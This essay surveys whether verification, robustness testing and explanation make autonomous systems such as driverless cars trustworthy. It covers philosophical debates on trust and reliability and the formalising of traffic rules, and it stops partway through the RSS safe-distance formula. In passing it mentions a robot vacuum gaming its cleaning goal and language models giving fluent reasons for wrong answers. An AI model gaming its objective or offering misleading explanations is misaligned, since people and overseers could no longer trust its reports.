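# Robust, safe and explainable autonomous systems: whether verification and explanation make them trustworthy

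## What trust in an autonomous system means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its actions with little or no human direction while it runs. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, hospital robots and software agents that act on someone's behalf. Such a system can do harm before anyone can step in, so engineers try to show beforehand that people can safely depend on it. Three approaches get most of the attention: proving mathematically that the system follows stated rules, testing whether it keeps working in bad conditions, and explaining why it acted as it did. Critics argue that these methods don't establish what trust requires. Some add that the effort would do more good if it went into collecting operating records (the measured history of a system's performance in real use), holding companies to account, and giving injured people a way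 to seek redress.

The disagreement is hard to follow without fixed definitions of a few terms, several of which engineers, philosophers and regulators use differently. A driverless car can illustrate all the terms.

### The vocabulary

The computer scientist Michael Fisher (2019) distinguishes automatic, adaptive and autonomous behaviour in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*. Wipers on a timer are automatic because designers fixed their activity in advance. Cruise control that keeps a gap to the car ahead is adaptive because it corrects itself using feedback. A car that comes up behind a stopped van and chooses whether to wait or pull out is autonomous because its choice depends on how the software interprets the situation at that moment. It is less settled how much human involvement an autonomous system can have. UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder,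 refers to "varying levels of human control" in *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, which includes a car whose driver must stay ready to take the wheel.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure could harm them. A passenger who gets into a driverless taxi and opens a book trusts it. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the car and its operator that justify her dependence, such as brakes that work in the wet and managers who take the fleet off the road when they find a fault. Reliance is the act of depending on the system, with or without trust. Someone with no other way home may rely on a taxi she distrusts. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, as when a safety driver, employed to take over from a test car in trouble,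 keeps his hands in his lap while the car drifts towards the kerb.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be that it never enters a junction on a red light. Verification checks whether the car meets that requirement. Engineers can run the car through thousands of simulated junctions or attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every case within stated assumptions. Validation checks whether the requirement itself fits what people need. Fisher describes verification as checking whether engineers are building the system right, and validation as checking whether they are building the right system. If an ambulance with its siren on is stuck behind the car at a red light, a car that sits still passes verification but may well fail validation.

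Robustness means continuing to work when something disturbs the inputs or the conditions, whether by accident (low sun in the camera) or through an attacker (stickers on a stop sign). Usage of this term also varies. Desmond Higham, who co-edited a 2026 theme issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A* on AI for safety-critical systems, uses "security" for resistance to perturbations of the input and "robustness" for resistance to natural or unexpected changes in a system's surroundings and data. He illustrates security with a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being". After a change to its pixels that a human reader cannot see, a state-of-the-art AI system read "not" as "now".

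An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced an output or took an action. It can be a short message on a passenger's screen, such as "Slowing for cyclist", or a longer reconstruction for a crash investigator. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually caused the output or action.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that people confuse trust with trustworthiness. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she said that trustworthiness matters more, and that the hard part is aligning trust with trustworthiness and mistrust with untrustworthiness. A driverless car may be trustworthy or not, and people may trust it or not, which gives four possible combinations.

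| | The car is trustworthy | The car is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | They ride, and the car handles their city well | They ride, and the car misses a pedestrian at night |
| People do not trust it | They drive themselves, less safely than the car would have | They stay out of a car that would have hurt someone |

Staying out of an unsafe self-driving car is as good a result as riding in a safe one, so "more trust" is a poor goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill's example of too much trust is the people who put their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She recommends trust that is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

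A method can move people up or down this table without moving the car sideways. Suppose a manufacturer adds a screen that shows passengers each pedestrian the car has detected, and changes nothing in the driving software. Passengers may well relax. The car brakes exactly as well or as badly as it did the week before, so the new trust has no new trustworthiness under it. (If the screen also let passengers notice the pedestrians that the car missed, the case would be different, because they would then have grounds for refusing the ride.)

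A system can also become safer without its users knowing. Suppose engineers try to prove that the car's braking controller always reacts in time, find a bug, fix it and complete the proof. The car is now safer, but its passengers don't know. This seems to have been normal in the verification field. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how autonomous machines can give their users grounds for trust, found that only a few verification researchers consider how to communicate their results to users. Its main example of an exception is a method by Raman and colleagues, intended for a robot assistant in a hospital. The user types an instruction such as "Go to the kitchen", and software translates it into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always or eventually. The software then either builds a controller that is correct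 by construction or reports which instructions make a correct controller impossible. According to the survey, even this method does not formally account for how the report affects the user's trust.

O'Neill applies the same standard to auditing in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. She argues that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party decides whether to give it. An audit is properly linked to trust only because a good audit can support trustworthiness and reveal whether it is present. There is no obvious reason to hold a proof, an attack test or an explanation to a lower standard.

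### How proof, robustness and explanation became a group

An early and widely endorsed statement of the engineering programme is the paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It grew out of a 2015 conference and served as the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The authors repeat a warning from the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe, and they divide the work of providing that means into four areas:

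- verification, or how to prove that a system satisfies certain formal properties;
- validity, or how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences;
- security, or how to stop unauthorised parties from manipulating it;
- control, or how people can keep meaningful control of it once it runs, in case they built it wrong.

Verification is distinct from validity because a proof about an agent is conditional. In the form Russell and colleagues give, a verification theorem establishes that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For a car, φ might include the assumption that no vehicle reverses towards it on a motorway, and ψ might be that it never causes a collision.

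A verified agent can still go wrong in two ways. The assumption φ may be false, for example because somebody reverses on the motorway, and the proof then no longer rules out a violation of ψ. Or the agent may satisfy ψ and still behave badly. Their example of this is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt. (Similarly, a car could satisfy "never cause a collision" by never leaving the garage.) The two faults can also combine, when ψ requires behaviour that is harmless while φ holds but harmful once φ fails.

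"Desirable" has no formal definition of its own, so nobody can straightforwardly prove that satisfying the specification ψ leads to desirable behaviour. Writing a good ψ is also difficult. This main objection to relying on proof alone already appears in a founding document of the proof-based programme.

Explanation is not among the four areas, and the argument for including it is different. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes that argument under the heading "Explanations Foster Trust and Verifiability". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. A driving system might likewise get the right answers in tests for reasons that will not hold on the road, and someone who can follow its reasoning has a chance of catching this. The same chapter adds that explaining oneself helps to build trust between humans, and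 so should be part of how humans and machines interact. This second reason is much weaker, because an explanation that builds trust as a courtesy can do so for any system, including an unreliable one. An explanation used to check a system can lower trust, and rightly, when it exposes a problem like that of Clever Hans.

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission put the ingredients into one official list. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

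1. human agency and oversight;
2. technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
3. privacy and data governance;
4. transparency, which includes explaining decisions in a manner suited to the person concerned;
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
6. societal and environmental well-being;
7. accountability, which includes auditability and accessible redress.

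In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess their own systems.

*Trustworthy AI* (2020), published a year after the guidelines, makes the most direct case for proof in a section titled "Verify, to Trust". It argues that formal verification either establishes a property once and for all over a large domain, such as every possible input, or produces a counterexample that engineers can learn from. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon already use such methods. These claims are uncontroversial, but the section then concludes that provable guarantees "thus increase one's trust that the system will behave as desired". That conclusion assumes that the specification captures what people desire, because the guarantee covers only the specification.

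Britain meanwhile set up a £33 million research programme on all of these qualities, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which consisted of six projects and a coordinating hub. The University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* gives the hub's aim as systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Horizon's announcement of the hub, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, begins with the effect of public opinion on industries such as GM crops and fracking, which suggests that public acceptance was part of the motive. By O'Neill's standard, acceptance is worth having only where the system is trustworthy.

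*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the programme's researchers, counts autonomous systems as trustworthy when their design, engineering and operation generate positive outcomes and mitigate harmful ones. It lists explainability, robustness, and verification and validation among seven factors on which trustworthiness can depend, along with adaptability, security, governance and ethics. Read literally, this definition makes proof and explanation possible causes of trustworthiness or possible evidence for it, rather than parts of it, and somebody has to show in each case that they play either role. The definition is also hard for a regulator to apply, because she must decide whether to allow a car on the road before there are many outcomes to examine.

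Fisher divides trustworthiness into reliability (the robot works predictably) and beneficiality (it is trying to help). He holds that formal verification can give much greater confidence in both, especially beneficiality, because verification exposes what the system intends. That works for the architecture he recommends, in which a decision-making component has explicit goals and reasons for its choices, but a neural network trained on driving footage has no explicit goals to inspect.

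Comments on the EU guidelines in AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* question what the word "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether it is supposed to describe the AI or the people behind it. Three years after the guidelines, Reinhardt's *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (2022) still found an apparent consensus that AI should be trustworthy, but much less clarity about what that entails. The question of whether trustworthiness belongs to the AI or to people matters more for what follows, because a proof or an explanation concerns the machine, and much of the case against relying on them is that we should examine the people instead.

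### The opposing claim, weak and strong

The weaker form of the claim is that verification and explanation measure the wrong thing. The claim about verification has support within engineering. *Autonomics* (2019), which proposes a common foundation for building autonomous systems, concedes that formal verification may reach only components or simplified models, because the number of states a whole system can be in grows too fast to check. It adds that specifying the desired behaviour in terms that match users' expectations is even harder. The claim about explanation appears in the title of Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* and in a panel discussion reported in GovInsider's *Beyond explainability*. The panel's theme was that trust in high-stakes AI depends on how institutions test, monitor and challenge their systems, and on whether they can stand behind the results. Both sources state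 a position, but neither is evidence that explanations fail.

The stronger form of the claim adds that verification and explanation displace methods that would work better. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) comes nearest to this. It sorts systems into four classes by how valid their outputs are and how explainable they are, and argues that validation can improve safety, fairness and trust even where explanation is limited. Validation here means checking, before and after release, that the outputs are reliable, which is a broader sense than Fisher's. The paper therefore argues that policy should centre on such checks, backed by third-party audits, common standards and liability.

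The strong claim, displacement, is about budgets, rules and attention, so a method's defects alone can't establish it. The weak claim can be true of every method on the list while the strong claim is false. A proof that covers very little does damage only if the regulator accepts it in place of crash data. The official documents support the strong claim only modestly, since the EU list includes audit and redress as well as explanation. Some advocates of explanation also want it for accountability. *Trustworthiness by design* (Moreau and Mousavi, 2024) calls for post-crash explanations that lead to better designs.

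### Three questions for any method

Both forms can be tested by asking what each method establishes, under which assumptions, and whether it gives anyone better grounds for relying on the system.

A proof that a self-driving car never enters a junction on red probably shows only that the control software never commands the car forward while the perception software reports a red light. Applying that result to the car itself means assuming that the report is correct and that the brakes do what the software commands. If low sun washes out the signal, the car can run the light even though the proof is still valid.

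The passenger's reliance is no better founded unless she, or someone acting for her, learns of the result and its assumptions and behaves differently because of it. A regulator, for example, might keep the car out of places where the sun sits low behind the signals. The word "anyone" matters in the third question because methods serve different people. Moreau and Mousavi examined automated loan decisions, where an explanation can help the applicant correct something and can also help the lender demonstrate compliance to its regulator, though an explanation that helps the lender may not help the applicant.

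The third question leaves open what counts as a good foundation for trust. A passenger might know that the taxi has driven many miles in her city without injuring anyone, but nothing about how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether her trust lacks anything as a result.

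## Whether trust needs understanding or only a good record

At the World Summit AI conference in 2018, Cassie Kozyrkov, then chief decision scientist at Google, posed a choice between two spaceships. Precise equations describe how the first one works, but it has never flown. Nobody knows how the second one flies, but it has passed extensive testing and flown successfully for years.

It is hard not to prefer a spaceship with a good record that nobody understands to an untested one whose equations are known, because a ship as built may differ from its design. But this preference depends on the next flight resembling the earlier ones. If every flight so far went to the Moon and this one goes to Mars, the record is weak evidence about a journey of several months, whereas someone with the equations can at least work out which parts the longer trip will strain. If the operator replaced the fuel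 pump last week, an engineer who understands the ship can tell how much of the old record still applies. If nobody understands the ship, the cautious approach is to start the record again from zero. Operators of driverless cars face the same two problems whenever they enter a new city or update the software.

The example also considers only the passenger. Few passengers could follow the equations or audit the flight log, so on either ship she depends on somebody else's report. If the second ship explodes, nobody knows what to repair. When the failures that matter are rare, it also takes a very large number of flights to establish a good record statistically.

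For most real systems, we have some understanding of how they work and some record of how they perform. For an airliner, we have plenty of both. So the useful question is what understanding adds once the tests and the record are good.

### The case that reliability is enough

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the most developed argument that it adds nothing essential, in a 2021 article on medical AI. They call their view computational reliabilism. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, trace it back to earlier work on computer simulations, which can also be too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. With its steps written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

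1. A person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time.
2. People can establish that a process is reliable without knowing how it reaches its results.
3. People who are justified in believing the outputs are also justified in acting on them, even when mistakes are costly.
4. So people may use the system in high-stakes work without explanations of its outputs.

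Everything hangs on how people could establish reliability from outside. Durán and Jongsma give four sources of warrant, which are easy to picture for a driverless car:

- verification and validation, such as a proof that the braking controller always reacts in time;
- robustness analysis, such as measurements of how far pedestrian detection degrades in fog;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, such as the crash record of earlier versions;
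- expert knowledge, such as what engineers know about how cameras fail.

Two of these, verification and robustness analysis, are what the engineering programme produces. So a computational reliabilist rejects the demand for explanation but does not object to proof, and anyone who wants to dismiss both needs a different argument. Computational reliabilism also requires much more than tests and a history, which are all that Kozyrkov's second ship has.

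Judging whether a system is reliable can require expert knowledge as well as test results. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2026) gives the example of software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Such software might do well on a technical accuracy test, but it would not count as reliable by Durán and Jongsma's standard, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. That seems right, but it means that somebody has to understand, at least in outline, what the system is responding to before its test score can count as evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma themselves waver on this. Ferrario and Loi quote them as holding both that more transparency "is not always necessary" and that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

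Buijsman separates whether a belief is justified from whether it is right to use a system on people, and he thinks the case for opaque AI needs an extra moral premise to get from one to the other. He finds that premise in what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, the idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. A criminal trial is the usual example. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a verdict can still be justified if the court consistently followed a procedure that usually gets things right.

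The bioethicist Alex London makes a version of this argument based on harm to patients. Doctors are bad at explaining their own decisions and have often relied on treatments without a theory of why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. London sees no reason to hold software to a higher standard. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its decisions can be explained, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo unnecessary tests.

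London's argument has two limits. He restricts it to fields where people lack knowledge of the underlying causes, which describes much of medicine but only part of driving. Engineers know why wet brakes stop a car late, but they know much less about what a pedestrian at the kerb will do next. The argument also depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and Buijsman cites four empirical studies that failed to find a clear one. London's reasoning gives a hospital no reason to refuse an equally accurate system that its doctors can understand.

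Maya Krishnan, another philosopher on this side, responds to the worry that an opaque system may discriminate without anyone noticing. She argues that auditors can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups of people, and that developers can correct it, without an explanation of any single output. Buijsman lists Scott Robbins among the writers who want high-stakes decisions explained, although Robbins calls explicability for AI "a misdirected principle" in the title of his 2019 paper. Robbins objects to attaching the demand for explanation to the machine instead of the decision.

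### A legal case against explanations

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, reach a similar practical conclusion by a different argument, without claiming that a good record is enough. They ask why the law makes officials give reasons, identify four purposes, and check whether explanations that software gives to the people it affects could serve those purposes.

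One purpose of giving reasons is to improve the decision itself. A judge who must write down her reasons slows down and thinks about what colleagues and appeal courts will say, but software is not under that pressure. Another purpose is due process, the right to a hearing and a challenge. Current methods produce something more like a clue for an expert than an explanation in the legal sense, and the parties are often adversaries. A lender has little incentive to explain a rejection candidly to a borrower who wants to overturn it. Giving reasons also acknowledges the people involved as autonomous agents, and the paper questions whether a machine can do this for anybody.

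The remaining purpose of explanation is to strengthen the authority of whoever decides, and they think machine explanations do this too well. Language models can give fluent reasons for wrong answers. The paper also cites an earlier survey of hundreds of papers on explanation, which found that work aimed at showing how a system operates had levelled off or declined, while work aimed at raising users' confidence or persuading them to buy had grown sharply. That survey ended in 2017, so it is weak evidence about the field today.

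The argument is good against a legal right to explanations for laypeople, but weaker against explanation in general, because it doesn't apply to engineers who use explanations to find faults. Even the point about pressure seems a little hasty, since a developer who must explain a system's decisions to a court may well build it differently. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that effects on the people around the model need more study, and that they have no alternative to offer.

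### Whether "trust" is the wrong word

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, thinks the discussion starts from the mistaken premise that software can be trusted. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Software is not a peer, so in her view people cannot trust it. More importantly, they should not need to, because they can know how likely a system is to perform its task and can hold the humans behind it to account when it causes damage.

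Bryson rejects the objection that AI is too complex for accountability. She answers that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, even though the brains of the people who work in them are far harder to understand than any machine. Records of who did what and why make this possible. She wants software developers to log who wrote each piece of code, when and why, which data and libraries they used, how they tested the system before release and how they monitored it afterwards. She wants developers who can't show this diligence to be liable for the harm their systems cause.

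The argument about the word "trust" is mostly a dispute over definitions. If trust is a willingness to depend, passengers trust cars every day, and using a different word doesn't settle whether they should. The argument about accountability is substantive, but it still relies on explanation. Bryson's model case is the driverless car, and she says that after every fatality the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, how it interpreted its sensor readings and "why it acted in the way it did". The last of these is an explanation, though it is given to an investigator after the crash instead of to a passenger before it, and only if the company releases its logs in full.

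The kind of mistakes that machines make poses another challenge to the word. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man, Roger, who sorts photographs of cubes from other photographs. Roger is nearly always right, but when he gets a cube wrong, he calls it something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such a mistake should shake people's confidence in Roger's other answers too. Image-recognition networks do make such mistakes. In a 2014 demonstration, changes to a photograph that a human could barely notice led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

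Philosophers who took up the example call these answers strange errors. They strike people as wildly wrong, and they result from features of the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant. They matter to reliabilism because an error rate does not distinguish them from other errors. Suppose an oncologist decides correctly about chemotherapy in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a system does so in 990. By error rates alone, the system's answer is better justified whenever the two disagree. A patient could reasonably want to know what the system's ten mistakes were like before accepting that conclusion.

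A reliabilist can reply that a proper record should weight mistakes by the harm they do. But this accounts only for mistakes that have already happened, and no finite set of tests can rule out a worse one. Humphreys proposed accepting only models whose answers always fall within a fixed distance of the truth, but no finite set of tests can establish that either. His rule could also mean rejecting accurate models for less accurate ones that err in familiar ways.

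Explanations of individual outputs don't solve the problem either. Knowing why the network labelled the image "gibbon" helps after the error. To predict the next strange error, engineers would need a general theory of which inputs cause them, and no such theory existed when these philosophers wrote. This is a stronger argument for understanding the technology scientifically than for showing users an explanation of each output.

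Strange errors also expose a gap in Bryson's scheme. A company might log everything, test thoroughly and still ship a car that makes a mistake nobody could have predicted. Because the company can prove its diligence, her rule appears to clear it of liability, leaving the injured person with nothing. Those who stress strange errors therefore want victims compensated whether or not anyone was at fault, and careless developers penalized.

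### What an explanation adds to a test report

The computer scientist Michael Winikoff holds that appropriate trust in autonomous systems has three prerequisites: recourse for people harmed by the system's decisions, an ability to explain its behaviour, and verification that it behaves as it should. Requiring all three for every user looks too strong, since people rightly trust lifts without being given an explanation of how they behave. The requirement is more plausible if the understanding can belong to experts, such as the engineers and inspectors who understand lifts.

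Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, give a definition that makes room for this difference between people. Whether a system is trustworthy depends on who is asking and on the setting, and two conditions must both hold:

- (a) the system does its job properly in that setting;
- (b) the person in question would have good grounds for thinking so, whether or not she actually does.

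On this definition, a new cancer detector can be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. "Works properly" is deliberately vague. A hiring system that meets every written requirement but treats applicants unfairly doesn't work properly.

Kästner and colleagues want designers to aim for trustworthiness rather than trust. Designers control the system and can supply grounds for believing in it, whereas trust also depends on advertising, habit and what people's friends think. People also tend to lose trust in a system that doesn't work once it fails, possibly after it has hurt someone. Under condition (b), explanation is one way to give the oncologist grounds for believing in the system. It may not increase her trust, since it may expose a fault, as with Clever Hans.

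Kästner and colleagues require the person to have grounds of her own. Ferrario and Loi show that this requirement is compatible with computational reliabilism, although the two seem to conflict. Durán and Jongsma recommend *tested* reliability, and test results can serve as the person's own grounds. Both sides can agree that the oncologist needs evidence, but they disagree about whether an explanation gives her any that a test report doesn't.

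Ferrario and Loi think that trust in the machine by itself does not require understanding it. They take trusting something to mean relying on it with little or no monitoring. For trust to be of the right kind, the person must have good grounds for believing that the system is reliable, the system's actual reliability must cause that belief, and the belief must lead her to check the system less. A physician fails this test if he stops checking a system's diagnoses because its new version displays summary statistics of the training data, since the display gives him no reason to check less.

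Explanations do poorly by this standard because, unlike tests, they don't measure how reliable a system is. A user who studies explanations of a system's outputs is also monitoring the system more, although trust was supposed to let her monitor it less.

An explanation that doesn't make a machine more reliable can still give people a better reason to trust a doctor and a machine working together. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than doctors of his experience. He then sees from a map that the pixels that contributed most to its answer are far from the lesion, and he goes with his own judgement. The explanation may have made the pair more reliable, which gives the patient a better reason to trust them. For the public to trust AI, it must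 therefore be able to trust the users of AI not to trust it completely.

Ferrario and Loi also consider whether a patient gains a reason to trust the machine itself when she learns that developers used explanations to find and fix faults before release. They answer that the test results justify her trust, because the fixes show up in those results. They add that it would be a mistake to prefer an explainable model tested on limited data over an opaque one that has succeeded in many more and more varied cases.

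This answer is convincing as long as the tests match the conditions of use. When they no longer match, as on the flight to Mars, what the developers learned while debugging may be the best guide to what will fail, so explanation seems to contribute most where the record is weakest.

To support their case for the doctor and system as a pair, Ferrario and Loi use explainability in place of a track record. Nobody has large test sets for particular doctors working with particular systems, and hospitals would be reluctant to publish the results. This works only if doctors who receive explanations catch more errors, which Ferrario and Loi acknowledge they argued from first principles. Their argument also requires a user. A test car with a safety driver is a pair in their sense, but an empty driverless taxi is not. Explanations can help the taxi's engineers before the journey and investigators after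 it, but hardly anyone during it.

### Better outcomes may need explanations too

Buijsman argues that understanding matters even if, as reliabilists hold, only outcomes count. In high-stakes work, a person usually decides what to do with a system's output, so the system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the resulting decisions. Experiments have repeatedly found people following accurate systems too little or inaccurate ones too much. Good explanations should help people tell which outputs to believe, although Buijsman admits that the common methods have shown little or no benefit so far. He thinks this is because current methods fail to produce understanding, not because understanding is useless. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to refute, because any explanation that doesn't help can be dismissed as not a real explanation.

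His other argument is that procedures improve when people can contest decisions and trace errors to their causes. Someone with a faulty record can ask the company to correct the data, but someone who objects to the reasoning needs to know what it was. For developers, Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. People could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour without any special method, but the causes of subtler faults won't be as obvious. A diagnosis is still less useful than it would be for an ordinary machine, because developers have few ways to repair a network except to train it further.

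The argument about correcting mistakes applies fully to autonomous systems, but the one about people misusing advice doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, because the system's output controls the steering without a person acting on it. Buijsman also concedes that, in principle, people who care only about outcomes have no reason to reject an opaque system if it leads to better results despite all these difficulties.

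Other arguments for explanation, which Buijsman groups as procedural, appeal to more than outcomes. They start from the idea that a defendant should get a hearing even when the court would reach the right verdict without one. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which means being able to present one's interests, plan around the rules and seek a remedy for unfair treatment. Others appeal to a patient's dignity and autonomy, or to people's ability to shape their own lives. Seth Lazar focuses on power and argues that whoever governs others through software owes them an account of it, even if the software serves the common good.

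No operating record could answer these arguments, because they don't depend on how often the system is right. It is less clear how much explanation they require. If a public body published its system's aims, data, accuracy and bias, and how well human oversight works, citizens could object to the system as a whole without knowing its inner workings. Buijsman replies that this does little for someone with a complaint about her own case. The arguments clearly apply to a benefits office. They apply less well to a car that brakes for a cyclist, because the car isn't ruling on anyone's claim, although a person it has injured has good reason to demand an explanation.

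His solution is to require an explanation of the decision while leaving the machine opaque. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. A health insurer let software automatically approve claims with high scores and passed the rest to employees, who decided without AI assistance, so anyone whose claim was rejected could get reasons from the person who rejected it. A tool for suspected sepsis suggested which tests to run, and doctors based the diagnosis on the results.

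These arrangements keep the accuracy and avoid most of the problems of reliance. They work where someone can divide the task and there is time to wait. A delivery robot can stop at a difficult kerb and call an operator. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can't hand over hard cases this way, so the people responsible for it have to do more checking beforehand.

### Whether scrutiny and trust conflict

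*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that even if explanations help, asking for AI to be both explainable and trusted is incoherent, or at least unworkable. An explanation improves a decision only if the decision-maker reflects on it and stays ready to disagree. The paper adopts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which means putting questions about reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts her rope, for example, stops thinking about it and concentrates on the rock. A person therefore can't examine a system's reasons and leave the system unquestioned at the same time.

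The conflict between trust and scrutiny depends largely on the phrase "at the same moment". The climber presumably inspected her rope before she left the ground, and that inspection entitles her to forget about it on the way up. Scrutiny and trust can also belong to different people, as when an inspector examines a lift and passengers ride it without checking. The paper suggests dividing the two between different parties, or else rethinking what trust and explanation involve. And if trust means willingness to depend, it doesn't contradict scrutiny, since a patient can depend on a surgeon and still ask her questions.

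A problem remains for particular jobs. A safety driver has to let the car drive while being ready to doubt it at every moment. A doctor using a decision-support tool is in a similar position, and the paper's example shows how the problem can get worse. Zoe, a clinician, helps develop an AI prescribing tool by contributing her experience. Because she believes the tool suits her needs, she is more likely to stop questioning it, although she is probably the person best placed to notice its mistakes. Explanations may still help investigators after a malfunction, but they no longer make her a real check on the system.

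Whether this happens is a psychological question that logic won't settle. Some people may be able to rely on a tool and stay alert. If most can't, adding explanations won't fix a design that requires people to do both.

### Premises that need evidence

Philosophers can show what people who hold each position must also accept. Several of these commitments are factual claims, and some could be true of one system and false of another.

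| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A good record predicts performance after the conditions or the software change | Systems with good records that fail in new cities or after updates |
| Tests and proofs can establish reliability from outside | Serious failures in systems that passed them |
| Explanations reflect what actually produced the output | Explanations that stay the same when the real cause changes |
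| People who receive explanations catch more errors | Experiments in which they accept wrong answers just as often |
| Companies can be held to account through logs and liability | Investigators who can't get the logs, or can't find a cause in them |

All of these tests work only if people can recognise a failure. A car that waits forty seconds behind a parked van has either driven safely or blocked the road, depending on what somebody decided it should do.

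## Writing down what the system must do

That forty-second wait counts as a failure only if the car broke a rule. "Don't wait longer than necessary" is too vague, because the car's engineers and the drivers stuck behind it could all accept that rule and still disagree about whether the wait broke it. Proofs, simulated tests and the software that monitors a car while it drives all need rules that a computer can check. Most people who try to write such rules for driving start from traffic law, which is already written down.

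### From a sentence to a formula

German traffic law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe a way to formalize such rules. They first split the rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). They then collect the exceptions and add to the premise the condition that none of them holds. Finally, they break both parts down into facts that a program can check, such as which car is ahead and how fast it is going.

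Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use a formula of this kind to check driving decisions that a language model proposes, before the car carries them out. In words, their formula for the following distance is:

> **always** (if another vehicle is ahead, then the gap to it is larger than the safe distance)

In linear temporal logic, the formal language used in the hospital-robot method, the operator "always" applies the rule at every moment. In practice, it covers only the period for which the software plans ahead, which was 2.5 seconds in Lin and colleagues' case study. A separate emergency plan has to keep the car safe after that.

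Rules about the order of events need "until". Esterle and colleagues read the law on overtaking as forbidding a driver to move back in before there is a safe gap to the car behind. One could write this as "(stay in the overtaking lane) **until** (the gap is safe)". But the standard "until" also requires the second part to come true eventually. A driver who never finds a safe gap and stays in the overtaking lane to the end of the motorway would break the formula, but probably not the law. Logicians have a weaker operator without this requirement, but the rule's writer has to notice that it is needed. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), rules to obey mostly use "always", while descriptions of dangerous situations mostly use "eventually" and "until".

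In formalising traffic rules, exceptions cause more trouble than operators. German drivers need not keep right if traffic density justifies it, but Esterle and colleagues found no density figure that an autonomous car could use. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) formalises the ban on overtaking on the right, which has an exception for congested traffic. Its road model omits vehicle speed, so it cannot express congestion.

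### How far is a safe distance?

The formula for following another car is useless without a definition of "safe distance". A well-known one comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to be reasonably careful when one's actions could harm others. They aim for a car that never causes an accident. They don't promise that it will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it. RSS formalises five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

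The worst case for that rule is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. The smallest safe gap is:

> d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the rear car accelerates during it. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at B or less. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers while responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the front car covers before it stops. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

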